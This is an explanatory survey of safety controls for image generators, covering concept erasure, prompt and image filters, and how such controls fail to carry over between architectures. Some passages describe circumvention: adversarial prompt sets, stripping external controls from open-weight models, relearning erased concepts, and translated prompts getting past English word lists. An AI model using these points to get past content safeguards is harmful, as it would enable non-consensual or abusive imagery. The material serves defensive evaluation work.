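# Model-agnostic safety controls for generative models

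## How do image generators work, and why does a safety fix for one fail to fit the next?

A *safety control* is any mechanism that stops, alters or screens unsafe output from a generative model. It is model-agnostic if it works on more than one model without anyone having to retrain them. The best-studied case is the text-to-image generator, a neural network that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Developers train these generators on enormous collections of captioned images from the internet, which include pornography, violence and the work of living artists, and the trained network can depict all of it. A safety control can target such output by acting on the prompt, the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the image as it forms or the finished picture. Much of the research concerns *concept erasure*, which suppresses a generator's ability to depict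 a chosen concept, such as nudity, by changing its weights or its computation at run time.

Researchers developed many of these controls on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) released in August 2022. Within about two years, open-weight successors such as SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 had together replaced almost every component that the early controls acted on. A control that arrives late will soon also be a legal problem in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amends the EU's AI Act. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, it prohibits marketing, deploying or using AI systems that create non-consensual intimate material from 2 December 2026. In its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Orrick specifies that this means realistic imagery of identifiable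 people, lists child sexual abuse material as a further prohibition, and interprets the scope as wider than apps designed for those purposes.

### One prompt through a latent diffusion model

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder to turn a prompt such as "a cat on a red sofa" into an image.

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), pads the sequence to a fixed length and passes it to CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP returns one vector for each position in the sequence, and these vectors are the only form in which the prompt reaches the rest of the system. According to earlier analyses summarised in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026), the encoder's first layers hold a loose collection of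 visual attributes, which its last layers combine into a coherent meaning. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so meaning accumulates towards the end of the sequence. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in plots of the encoder's attention.

The picture begins as random noise. To save computation, the system works on a *latent*, a compressed representation much smaller than the pixel grid. At each of several dozen steps, a convolutional network called a U-Net predicts the noise in the latent, using the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded prompt. The sampler then removes part of that noise.

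The prompt enters the U-Net through *cross-attention*. In any attention layer, a query vector is matched against a set of key vectors, and the output is an average of value vectors, weighted by how well each key matches. In the U-Net the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text:

$$Q = W_Q Z_t, \qquad K = W_K C, \qquad V = W_V C, \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

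Here $Z_t$ stands for the image features at step $t$, $C$ for the encoded prompt and $d$ for the length of the vectors; the $W$ matrices are weights. An image patch whose query matches the key for "cat" receives mostly the value vector for "cat". The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ take only the encoded prompt as input, which is the same at every step and in every cross-attention layer.

Left like this, the images would follow the prompt only loosely. Samplers therefore use *classifier-free guidance*: they run the U-Net twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, write the combined prediction as

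$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise, $z_t$ the latent, $c$ the prompt and $\alpha > 1$ the guidance scale. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula would return the ordinary prediction for the prompt. In their tests of image quality the authors set $\alpha$ to 7.5, which pushes the latent far past that point, away from a generic picture and towards a cat on a red sofa. After the last step the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

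### Two ways of taking a concept out of the weights

Stable Diffusion shipped with a filter that blacks out images flagged as unsafe, but anyone with the code can switch it off. Retraining the model on filtered data is more thorough, but it takes far more computation. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a filtered dataset at 150,000 GPU-hours, and the resulting model still produced explicit images. Editing the weights of a trained model seemed to offer a similar effect for a tiny fraction of the computation, and the edit would be part of the model people download.

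Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), turns classifier-free guidance against the concept. The aim is a new model $\theta$ whose probability of producing an image $x$ falls the more strongly the original model $\theta^*$ associates that image with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

In terms of predicted noise this becomes a target that looks like the guidance formula with its sign reversed:

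$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

Training needs no existing pictures because the model being edited generates its own partly denoised image for the word "nudity". A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image twice, with the word and without it, and the two predictions are combined into a target. An optimiser then adjusts the edited model until its prediction for "nudity" matches the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss as the squared difference between the two. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 updates. Afterwards, the edited weights steer the output away from nudity when a user types the word.

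The effect of the erasure depends on which weights are adjusted. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it erases a concept when the prompt names it, which suits a named artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes the concept wherever it might appear. Nudity requires this, because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention it. At an erasure strength of $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's images by 7%; at $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. Some concepts were only partly erased, as when a model edited to erase churches mostly left out the crosses and still drew the buildings.

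Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does without training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, observed that if $W_K$ and $W_V$ translate text into visual content, one can rewrite the translation for chosen words. Let $E$ be the concepts to erase, $P$ the concepts to preserve, and $v_i^*$ the output that concept $c_i$ should have from now on. The new matrix $W$ minimises

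$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Write the vectors of the concepts to erase side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$, their new outputs as the columns of $V^*$, and the vectors of the concepts to preserve as the columns of $B$. Then

$$W = \big(V^{*}A^{T} + W^{\text{old}}BB^{T}\big)\big(AA^{T} + BB^{T}\big)^{-1}$$

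For an artist's name, the edit sets $v_i^*$ to the old output for "art". For "nudity", it uses the old output for an empty prompt, so the word now adds almost no visual content. The edit takes under a minute. It handled up to 100 artists at once with little damage to other images, but by 500 the model's images were badly degraded.

So each method requires a model with specific features. ESD, as published, needs a network that predicts noise and a clean division between layers that receive the prompt and layers that do not. UCE needs matrices whose only input is the encoded prompt.

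### What changed in diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 have no U-Net. In its place a *diffusion transformer* cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token and puts image tokens and text tokens into one sequence. Zhou and colleagues write the resulting *joint attention* with separate projections for the two kinds of token, joined before the attention step:

$$Q = [Q_I; Q_T], \qquad K = [K_I; K_T], \qquad V = [V_I; V_T]$$

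The subscript $I$ marks the image part and $T$ the text part. Every token can now use information from every other token, so information passes from image to text as well as from text to image.

That is enough to prevent UCE from working as designed. *EraseAnything++* (2026), a study of erasure in these models, points out that neither type of block in FLUX contains an explicit cross-attention layer, so edits designed for such layers cannot be transferred directly. The text part still has its own key and value matrices, but UCE's formula requires a fixed list of input vectors, which matrices deep in the network do not have. The encoded prompt enters a joint-attention network once, at the start, and mixes with the image from the first block onwards. A matrix deep in the network therefore receives a blend that varies with the image and the step, rather than the vector that the text encoder produced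 for "nudity".

The usual remedy is to edit the model where the text has not yet been mixed with the image. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) applies both UCE and its own closed-form edit to FLUX's embedding layers instead of its attention blocks. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rotates the key matrices of cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.4. FLUX.1-dev has no cross-attention layers, so the paper follows UCE's published code and applies the same formula to "specific embedding layers" instead. In the paper's tests, UCE also suppressed concepts less on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

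*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 by reinforcement learning, rewarding images that pass a nudity classifier and still fit a cleaned-up caption. To speed up training, it adds a "safe adapter", a small linear layer that produces separate keys and values for the last four tokens of the encoded prompt. CLIP pads short prompts at the end, so changes there do less harm to the intended meaning. The adapter also fits SDXL, which joins the output of two CLIP-type encoders and feeds it to cross-attention as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does. Han and Li call the mechanism agnostic to the text encoder, which seems reasonable within the U-Net family, but they concede that for FLUX the adapter "cannot be directly applied" and that "more modifications are needed".

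Adapting a safety fix to a new model takes time because someone has to study the new network, find the equivalent of the old component (if there is one) and test whether the edit still works. Computing time is seldom the obstacle, since UCE takes under a minute on any model it fits, and Han and Li report 12 GPU-hours of fine-tuning. The lag shows in two papers published in 2026, by Sun and colleagues and by Han and Li, which both ran their main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

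The training objective changed too. Most diffusion transformers learn by *flow matching*, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a latent should move between noise and image. Guidance keeps its form. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) writes it for FLUX-type models as

$$\tilde{u} = u(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[u(z_t, t, c) - u(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

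with $u$ for velocity, $\varnothing$ for the empty prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale. ESD seems to fare worse. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* leaves it out of its FLUX experiments because ESD works on predicted noise, and *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), on offensive lettering in generated pictures, calls it "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 for its flow-matching sampler.

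"Fundamentally" is too strong. In the simplest kind of flow matching the noisy latent lies on a straight line between the clean latent $x$ and the noise $\epsilon$, so that $z_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, and the network predicts $u = \epsilon - x$. It follows that $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)u$. Put this into ESD's target and the extra terms cancel, which leaves

$$u_{\text{target}} = u(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[u(z_t, t, c) - u(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

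This is the old rule with velocity in place of noise. Sun and colleagues report results for ESD on FLUX.1-dev, though its image quality was the worst of the four methods they compared on that model. But the published code does not carry over and, more seriously, neither does the choice of layers, because the distinction between ESD-x and ESD-u does not apply where every block handles text and image together.

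Generators also differ in their text encoders. According to *TEA* (2026), FLUX.1-dev uses two: CLIP supplies one summary vector for the whole prompt, and T5-XXL, a version of Google's T5 language network, supplies the sequence of token vectors. *EraseAnything++* describes FLUX more simply, as relying on T5 where Stable Diffusion uses CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large combines two CLIP encoders with T5-XXL, and some newer generators use a general-purpose language model to encode the prompt. In T5, each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it, so meaning spreads across the sequence instead of gathering at the end.

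Zhou and colleagues tested how this affects an erasure rule by blanking the value vectors of selected tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, blanking the content words removed a named character, Snoopy, while blanking the end-of-text positions worked better for nudity. Neither choice reliably removed the concept in FLUX. A rule such as "edit the last few tokens" makes sense for CLIP but has no obvious equivalent for T5. However, *EraseAnything++* finds a linear relation between text embeddings and FLUX's joint attention maps, which later methods can build on.

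### Autoregressive generators

An *autoregressive image generator*, such as VAR or Infinity-2B, produces an image piece by piece, either token after token or as a series of ever finer scales, and each piece depends on the ones before it. It does not denoise, so it predicts neither noise nor velocity, and Zhou and colleagues note that erasure methods built on either cannot be applied directly. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) likewise rules out MACE, a successor to UCE that trains a small add-on for each concept, because its training follows the schedule of a diffusion model.

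Text still reaches these autoregressive generators through attention. Zhou and colleagues write the keys and values as $K = W_K C$ and $V = W_V C$, exactly as in the U-Net. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, which such an autoregressive model has. UCE's original edit may therefore fit a model that shares almost nothing else with Stable Diffusion 1.4, but not FLUX, even though FLUX is a diffusion model like the one the edit was written for. Whether a control fits the next generator depends more on whether that generator has the component the control acts on than on whether the two generators belong to the same family.

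### How researchers score a control, and how the scores mislead

Testing a control requires prompts that would lead to unsafe images without it, a detector to judge the results, and some check that the control has not made harmless images worse. Nearly all the studies use the same few tools for this.

*I2P*, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts, is a set of 4,703 prompts in seven categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm. Many of the prompts don't mention the content they tend to produce, which makes the set a fair test of accidental harm. However, studies use I2P in different ways. Han and Li count exposed body parts over the full set and find 810 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lee and colleagues use a subset of 931 prompts and report 24.81% for unmodified Stable Diffusion, while Sun and colleagues report 52% for version 1.4. An I2P result is therefore hard to interpret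 without the same study's result for the unprotected model.

To test controls against deliberate misuse, researchers use published sets of *adversarial prompts*, which are designed to get unsafe images past a control. Han and Li use 285 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, 272 from P4D and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion. Some of these prompts fail even on an undefended model. On the P4D set, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced safe images 37% of the time, so a control that did nothing would still score 37% there.

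*NudeNet* is a detector that finds and labels exposed body parts in an image. Gandikota and colleagues ran it on I2P images and found 796 with exposed parts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 for the retrained version 2.0 and 134 after ESD. Han and Li later reported similar totals for the original model and for ESD, 810 and 133, so the count is at least repeatable. But feet, bellies and armpits make up 375 of Han and Li's 810 detections, so a control can improve its score a great deal by covering only those parts. Gandikota and colleagues also had to check one category by hand because the detector produced false positives in it.

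*Q16* is an image classifier for inappropriate content, including violence and gore, which NudeNet does not detect. Its classifications are coarse and can disagree with NudeNet's. DuMo, an erasure method that Han and Li include for comparison, reduces the NudeNet total from 810 to 45. On the sexual prompts of I2P, however, a fine-tuned Q16 still flags 33.1% of DuMo's images, against 35.6% for the unmodified model. Either DuMo leaves behind a lot of sexual content without nudity or Q16 reacts to something else in the images, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

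The *attack success rate* is the share of test prompts that still yield an image judged unsafe. For filters, the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that a control flags. The attack success rate depends on the prompts, the detector, the threshold and the generator's settings as well as the control. Two studies of the same methods on the same base model can therefore rank them in opposite orders. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, with NudeNet at the same threshold of 0.6, Han and Li's figures imply an attack success rate of about 5% for RECE, a refinement of UCE, and 27% for MACE, while Sun and colleagues report 18% for RECE and 5% for MACE. A ranking assembled from several studies deserves very little trust, though rankings within one study deserve some.

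To measure damage to harmless images, researchers generate pictures from the captions of COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and compute two scores. One is *FID*, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of the generated images with those of a reference set. Lower is better, but an erasure can lower FID without improving harmless images. The model edited with ESD-u scored 13.68 and the unmodified one 14.50. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this may be because COCO contains no nudity, so the images from a model that has lost nudity resemble it more. FID values also vary between laboratories. The published FID for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that steers the sampling, was 18.76, but Gandikota and colleagues obtained 25.29.

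The *CLIP score* uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. In the same ESD experiments, images from unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 0.1592 on COCO captions, higher than the 0.1561 for the real photographs those captions describe. The score is therefore a poor guide to small differences between two controls, though it can reveal when a model has stopped following prompts, as UCE's did with 500 artists erased.

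## What does it mean for a safety control to be model-agnostic?

Papers on safety controls often promise that a control will work on more than one generator, but they use the same terms for different promises. Lee and colleagues call their edited text encoder "model-agnostic" because several generators share the encoder they edited. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes its formula for cleaning up the encoded prompt as "architecture agnostic" and "plug-and-play". *Safe-Control* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls its trained add-on network "model-agnostic" and "plug-and-play", but limits it to generators "of similar denoising architecture". *GuardPaint* (2026) uses "plug-and-play" for a layer that repairs unsafe regions while the image is forming and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. A company that plans to replace its generator can't learn from any of these labels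 which parts of its safety work it will have to redo.

### Four meanings

A control may contain a rule (what to compute and what to do with the result), fitted numbers such as a classifier's weights, and code that attaches it to a generator. The four meanings of "model-agnostic" differ in how much of the control a developer can keep when the generator changes.

A control is the *same artefact* on every generator if the developer can move it between generators unchanged and without access to their internals. Classifiers of finished images meet this definition because they take pixels as input, whichever network produced them. Zhou and colleagues ran the nudity detector NudeNet, at a single threshold, on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and the autoregressive generator Switti-AR. They used it to score other controls, but a service could use the same program to block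 images. When a new generator arrives, the developer runs the classifier on its images and checks how often it flags harmless ones, because the classifier may not be equally accurate on every generator's images.

A *shared component* also keeps its fitted numbers, but it moves only between generators that share that part. Lee and colleagues changed the first block of CLIP's text encoder and reused the result in FLUX without further training. The developer needs access to the model's files to check that the new generator loads the same encoder and to swap in the edited version, and must then repeat the safety tests. If the new generator uses a different encoder, the developer has to redo the edit. If it uses several, unsafe meaning may still get through an unedited one. *PromptSafe* (2025) reports a similar dependence for soft prompts, which are trained vectors used alongside the user's prompt.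 Soft prompts trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 stayed effective on version 1.5, which has the same text encoder.

Two generators can also have parts that are similar but not identical. Meng and colleagues' add-on is a retrained copy of the encoding layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net. Its output feeds into the original U-Net's decoding layers, so it fits other models with a U-Net of the same shape. On prompts that combine a country's name with the word "body", the add-on reduced nudity by about 94% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by about 69% on Realistic Vision v5.1, a photorealistic derivative. Meng and colleagues attribute the good result on version 1.5 to the fact that versions 1.4 and 1.5 started from the same earlier weights and were trained on the same dataset.

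With *same rule, new hooks*, the developer keeps the formula, which has no fitted numbers, and writes new code to attach it to each generator. SAFREE is one example. It weakens the parts of an encoded prompt that lie close to a list of unsafe terms. Someone porting it has to intercept the new text encoder's output, re-encode the list of terms with that encoder and modify the latent features during sampling. This requires the generator's code and control over how it runs. Yoon and colleagues kept two of SAFREE's main settings fixed throughout their paper, so a port may need little tuning, but only a test on the new generator can establish that. The layer in *GuardPaint* probably belongs here too, because it acts on the denoising process and has to connect to each generator's sampler.

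*Same recipe, refitted* is the weakest of the four claims. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CSTI, a detector that reads the generator's internal activations early in sampling and stops the run if they look unsafe. The paper applies one procedure to five generators, but "detector weights are learned separately for each generator and risk concept". A developer with a new generator must choose a layer to read, run 144 examples of the unsafe concept and 256 harmless ones, fit a linear classifier to the activations and use another 200 harmless prompts to set the threshold. *AEGIS* (2026) seems to use "transfers" in this sense too. It moves a "localization-and-steering procedure" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev, and describes each move as an adaptation.

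### The work on the day a new generator arrives

| Kind of control | Code to write | Examples to run for fitting | Parameters to fit | Thresholds | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same artefact (finished-image classifier) | A connection to the generator's input or output | None | None | Check, perhaps reset | Prompts or finished images |
| Shared component (replaced text encoder) | A few lines to load the new file | None | None, if the shared part is identical | Check, if the control has any | Model files |
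| Same rule, new hooks (SAFREE) | New attachments to the encoder, layers or sampler | None | None | Check, perhaps reset | Code and run-time internals |
| Same recipe, refitted (CSTI) | New attachments, after choosing a layer | Several hundred | All | Set again | Code and run-time internals |

Whatever the kind of control, the developer also has to run both unsafe and harmless prompts through the new generator before relying on it.

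Refitting CSTI to a new generator takes a modest amount of computation. Li and colleagues stop a flagged run after 15 of its 50 steps, which takes 0.79 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 23.5 seconds on Z-Image, a newer diffusion transformer. If each of the 600 prompts needs one such run, preparing the detector for one concept takes about eight minutes on the older model and about four hours on the newer one, with a single RTX 4090 graphics card. The prompts can presumably stay the same from one generator to the next.

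Choosing the layer takes more care. At a 5% false positive rate, CSTI caught 74% of nudity prompts on SDXL at the earliest layer tested and 98% at the middle block. On Z-Image, it caught 42% of violence prompts at the first layer and 95.5% at layer 14. A developer who copied the layer position from an old network without checking it could lose much of the protection.

A control that needs no preparation may also take longer to run. In timings by Yoon and colleagues, ESD took about 4,500 seconds to prepare, UCE about one second and SAFREE none. Generating an image then took 9.85 seconds with SAFREE, against 6.78 seconds with a model edited by either ESD or UCE. On these figures, SAFREE takes more total time than ESD after about 1,500 images, and more than UCE after the first. *TEA* points out that run-time methods in general add overhead to every request, so the total grows with the number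 of users. For a busy service, this overhead can easily exceed an hour of preparation, so a weight edit may be faster overall if it works on the new generator at all.

### Training-free controls that do not move, and trained ones that do

"Training-free" and "model-agnostic" are independent properties, though papers often advertise them together. A control is training-free if nobody has to train the generator or an added module by gradient descent. The NSFW Text Classifier, a public model that Li and colleagues include for comparison, is a trained network, so it is not training-free. It can still be moved between generators unchanged because its only input is the prompt, and its average detection rate was the same 24.95% on all five generators.

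The classifier is perfectly portable but detects poorly, since the other six methods all had higher averages on every generator. Its constancy also has a drawback. The same prompt can lead to a harmless picture in one generator and an unsafe one in another, but the classifier gives it the same score in both cases.

By contrast, AdaVD, an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues, needed substantial redesign to work better on FLUX. It removes a concept from the value vectors in attention and needs no training, but they developed it for U-Net models and worked out its representation of the unwanted concept only for CLIP. On FLUX, the original version lowered the NudeNet total only from 460 to 291. To improve on this, they devised a new representation of the concept for T5, estimated a separate threshold for each layer and confined the change to the blocks where text and image values remain separate.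 The redesigned version lowered the total to 146, still without training the generator.

AdaVD did better on Stable Diffusion 3, where it reduced the total from 351 to 72, close to the redesigned version's 60. This may be because Stable Diffusion 3's transformer receives token vectors from CLIP as well as T5. A diffusion transformer alone evidently doesn't stop AdaVD from working.

The term "training-free" is also ambiguous about whether a method changes the model's weights. Yoon and colleagues classify UCE as training-free although it changes some of the generator's weights, whereas Zhou and colleagues put such edits in a separate category.

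### Hosted services and open weights

Most of these controls sit outside the generator's weights, and whoever runs the generator can remove them. In a *hosted* service, a company runs the generator on its own servers. Users have no access to the code, so they cannot leave out the classifier or detach a hook. People who download an *open-weight* model and run it themselves can remove an external control whenever they want. A replaced text encoder is hardly more secure, even though it consists of weights, because the original CLIP and T5 encoders are public and a user can put them back.

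This is a serious objection to treating such controls as a safeguard for open-weight models, but it is much weaker for hosted services, the setting Meng and colleagues assume. In their threat model, the attacker can only send prompts to an online generator, and the defender has full access to its parameters. They tested only public models, so their results are relevant to a company that offers one of these models as a service, but not to protecting a copy on somebody's own computer. The objection depends on who operates the generator, so a company that hosts an open-weight model can rely on external controls as much as the owner of a secret one can.

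However, a firm that builds an app on another company's closed generator usually has access only to the prompts and the finished images. It can screen either with a classifier, but only the generator's owner can replace the text encoder, attach SAFREE or fit CSTI.

Defenders of external controls can also reply that erasing a concept from the weights is not permanent. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that someone who holds the weights could still recover erased concepts in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev.

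The reply weakens the case for weight erasure, but erasure should still deter casual misuse more than a filter does, because anyone can switch off a filter in a moment, whereas restoring an erased concept takes some skill and computing time. Erasure deters very little if the unedited weights are already public, as they are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, because a user can download the original. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore have to apply erasure before the first release to get much protection from it.

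## How much can checks on the prompt and the finished image do?

Checks on the prompt or the finished image need only text or pixels, so they can be used with a new generator unchanged, though they may not work as well there.

### Word lists and prompt classifiers

The check that needs the least computing power refuses any prompt that contains a word from a list of forbidden words. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney used such a list. DALL-E 3 combined one with a classifier for the finished image and a language model that processed the prompt.

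Word lists work poorly when prompts use synonyms for the listed words. Liu and colleagues had a language model write unsafe prompts about 578 harmful concepts, with a harmless counterpart for each. A word list of the same 578 concepts classified 80.5% of the test prompts correctly. Its accuracy fell to 54.9% when synonyms replaced the listed words, close to the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the prompts were harmless. The researchers also asked a language model with seven billion parameters whether each prompt was unsafe. The model was less accurate than the list on the original wording, at 74.7%, but synonyms did not reduce its accuracy, which was 76.4%. It took 0.383 seconds to check each prompt.

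The paper's own method, Latent Guard, scored 86.8% and 82.8% and took about a millisecond. It is a small trained layer that reads the output of CLIP's text encoder and measures how close a prompt lies to each concept on a list. The operator can add concepts without retraining. Because it depends on the encoder, it is a shared component in the previous section's terms. A developer whose new generator lacks CLIP could run CLIP separately for this check, but CLIP may represent the prompt's meaning differently from the new generator.

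Operators can also use a ready-made text classifier. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tests open-source ones such as the NSFW ("not safe for work") Text Classifier and Detoxify, along with commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Alibaba. Among the newer models in *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B accepts only text, while Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety can take text and images together.

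### VALOR, a system that rewrites prompts

Refusing a prompt also discards whatever was legitimate in it. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes VALOR, which uses a language model to rewrite risky prompts.

VALOR begins with three tests of the prompt $p$. One looks for blocked words. Another uses a sentence encoder $f$ to turn the prompt into a vector and compares it with a set $U$ of unsafe phrases. It flags the prompt if the closest phrase is more similar than a threshold $\tau_s$:

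$$\max_{r \in U} \cos\big(f(p), f(r)\big) > \tau_s$$

The remaining test concerns combinations of things that may be acceptable separately, such as pole dancing in a parliament. It uses a list $L$ of sensitive places and a list $A$ of acts, and it flags a prompt only if both of these hold:

$$\max_{\ell \in L} \cos\big(f(p), f(\ell)\big) > \tau_v, \qquad \max_{a \in A} \cos\big(f(p), f(a)\big) > \tau_v$$

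A separate module parses the prompt and checks for a word such as "not" or "banned" that applies to an unsafe act. This check is needed because image generators handle negation badly, and the prompt "naked running is forbidden" may well produce a naked runner.

If neither the tests nor the grammar module finds anything, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise, a chat model rewrites it, with separate instructions for ordinary unsafe content, clashes with social norms and negated requests. The instructions for unsafe content list what to remove and suggest neutral language or artistic metaphor instead. VALOR tests the rewritten prompt before using it. An image checker then inspects the picture. If the picture fails, VALOR adds a phrase such as "in artistic illustration style, with safe and respectful composition" to the prompt and generates the picture once more.

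Zhao and colleagues tested the system with four chat models and four generators, including PixArt-α, another open-weight model. The table gives the share of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts that were judged safe.

| Chat model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PixArt-α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no protection) | 67.9% | 78.7% | 72.2% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 92.7% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
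| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 86.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | 92.0% | 98.7% | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.7% | 92.0% | 94.7% | 98.7% |

VALOR made every generator safer without changing it, but how well it worked depended on the chat model. The paper reports that every result is above 90%, but results with Qwen, the smallest of the four chat models, are below 90% on two generators. The version with Qwen also missed about a third of the prompts with negated or ambiguous intentions that needed rewriting.

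On Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR's 92.7% is no better than the scores of the best methods that change the generator or its computation. RECE reached 92.9%, SAFREE 92.2% and MACE 92.0%. VALOR did remove more unsafe content, 94.8% by NudeNet's count against 88.6% for ESD, the next best. It also did less harm to ordinary pictures. Its CLIP score on COCO captions was 24.65, the same as the unprotected model's, while RECE scored 23.40 and MACE 22.28. This is to be expected, since VALOR leaves most harmless prompts alone.

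The initial tests contribute little to safety. On a set of 412 prompts about social norms, Zhao and colleagues tried rewriting every prompt without testing it. This gave 97.3% safe images, against 96.8% for the full system. The half-point difference is probably noise, since the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 84.9% on this task in the paper's main results and 91.5% in this experiment. The tests do protect harmless requests, as the full system needlessly rewrote only 6.5% of them, while the simpler one rewrote them all.

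Rewriting added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt. With the slowest chat model, the time to generate an image with Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 1.8 to 4.3 seconds. Stable Diffusion 3.5 took 35.5 seconds without VALOR and at most 37.7 with it, so a prompt check adds proportionally less time when the generator is slower.

### Why the prompt is a poor guide to the picture

A prompt check has no information about what the generator will draw. In the top row of the table, the same sexual prompts produced unsafe images about 32% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about 6% of the time on PixArt-α. A classifier that refused all of these prompts would therefore block an image that would have been safe about 68% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about 94% of the time on PixArt-α.

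There is a similar gap for the prompts about social norms. Zhao and colleagues labelled 63% of them unsafe, yet at least 84.9% of the images that the four unprotected generators made from them were classified as safe. Some of those prompts evidently led to harmless pictures. Others may have produced the scene described, but a detector built for nudity or gore would not recognise it as a breach of social norms.

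The languages a generator can interpret also affect how well a prompt check works. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) translated a set of unsafe prompts into Chinese. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced no unsafe images from them, because it could not interpret the Chinese. VILA-U, a multimodal language model (one that handles images as well as text), produced unsafe images 24% of the time. An English word list that was adequate for Stable Diffusion would let all of the Chinese prompts through to VILA-U.

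### Classifiers and judges for the finished image

An image check examines the generator's actual output, but only after the service has generated the whole image. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, each blocked image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 wastes 35.5 seconds of computing, and a second attempt takes just as long. Most services make no second attempt, so the user gets a refusal or, with Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, a black rectangle.

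Older checkers are small classifiers. Stable Diffusion's filter, for example, looks for 20 concepts such as "nude" and "sex". Many newer ones are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes one with four billion parameters. Its input is an image and a safety policy in plain English, with the question of whether the image breaks the policy. The probability of a violation comes from how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Yes" rather than "No":

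$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

Here $LL$ is the log-likelihood of the word, and $T$ and $\alpha$ are settings that moderate the model's confidence. The operator chooses the probability at which to block.

Google's team trained the model on policies against sexually explicit content, dangerous content and violence. For each of the three policies, they generated about 10,000 images with Google's Imagen, and they added 120,000 pictures from the web. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, supplied the labels. The model is not meant to detect otherwise innocent images made offensive by text written in them.

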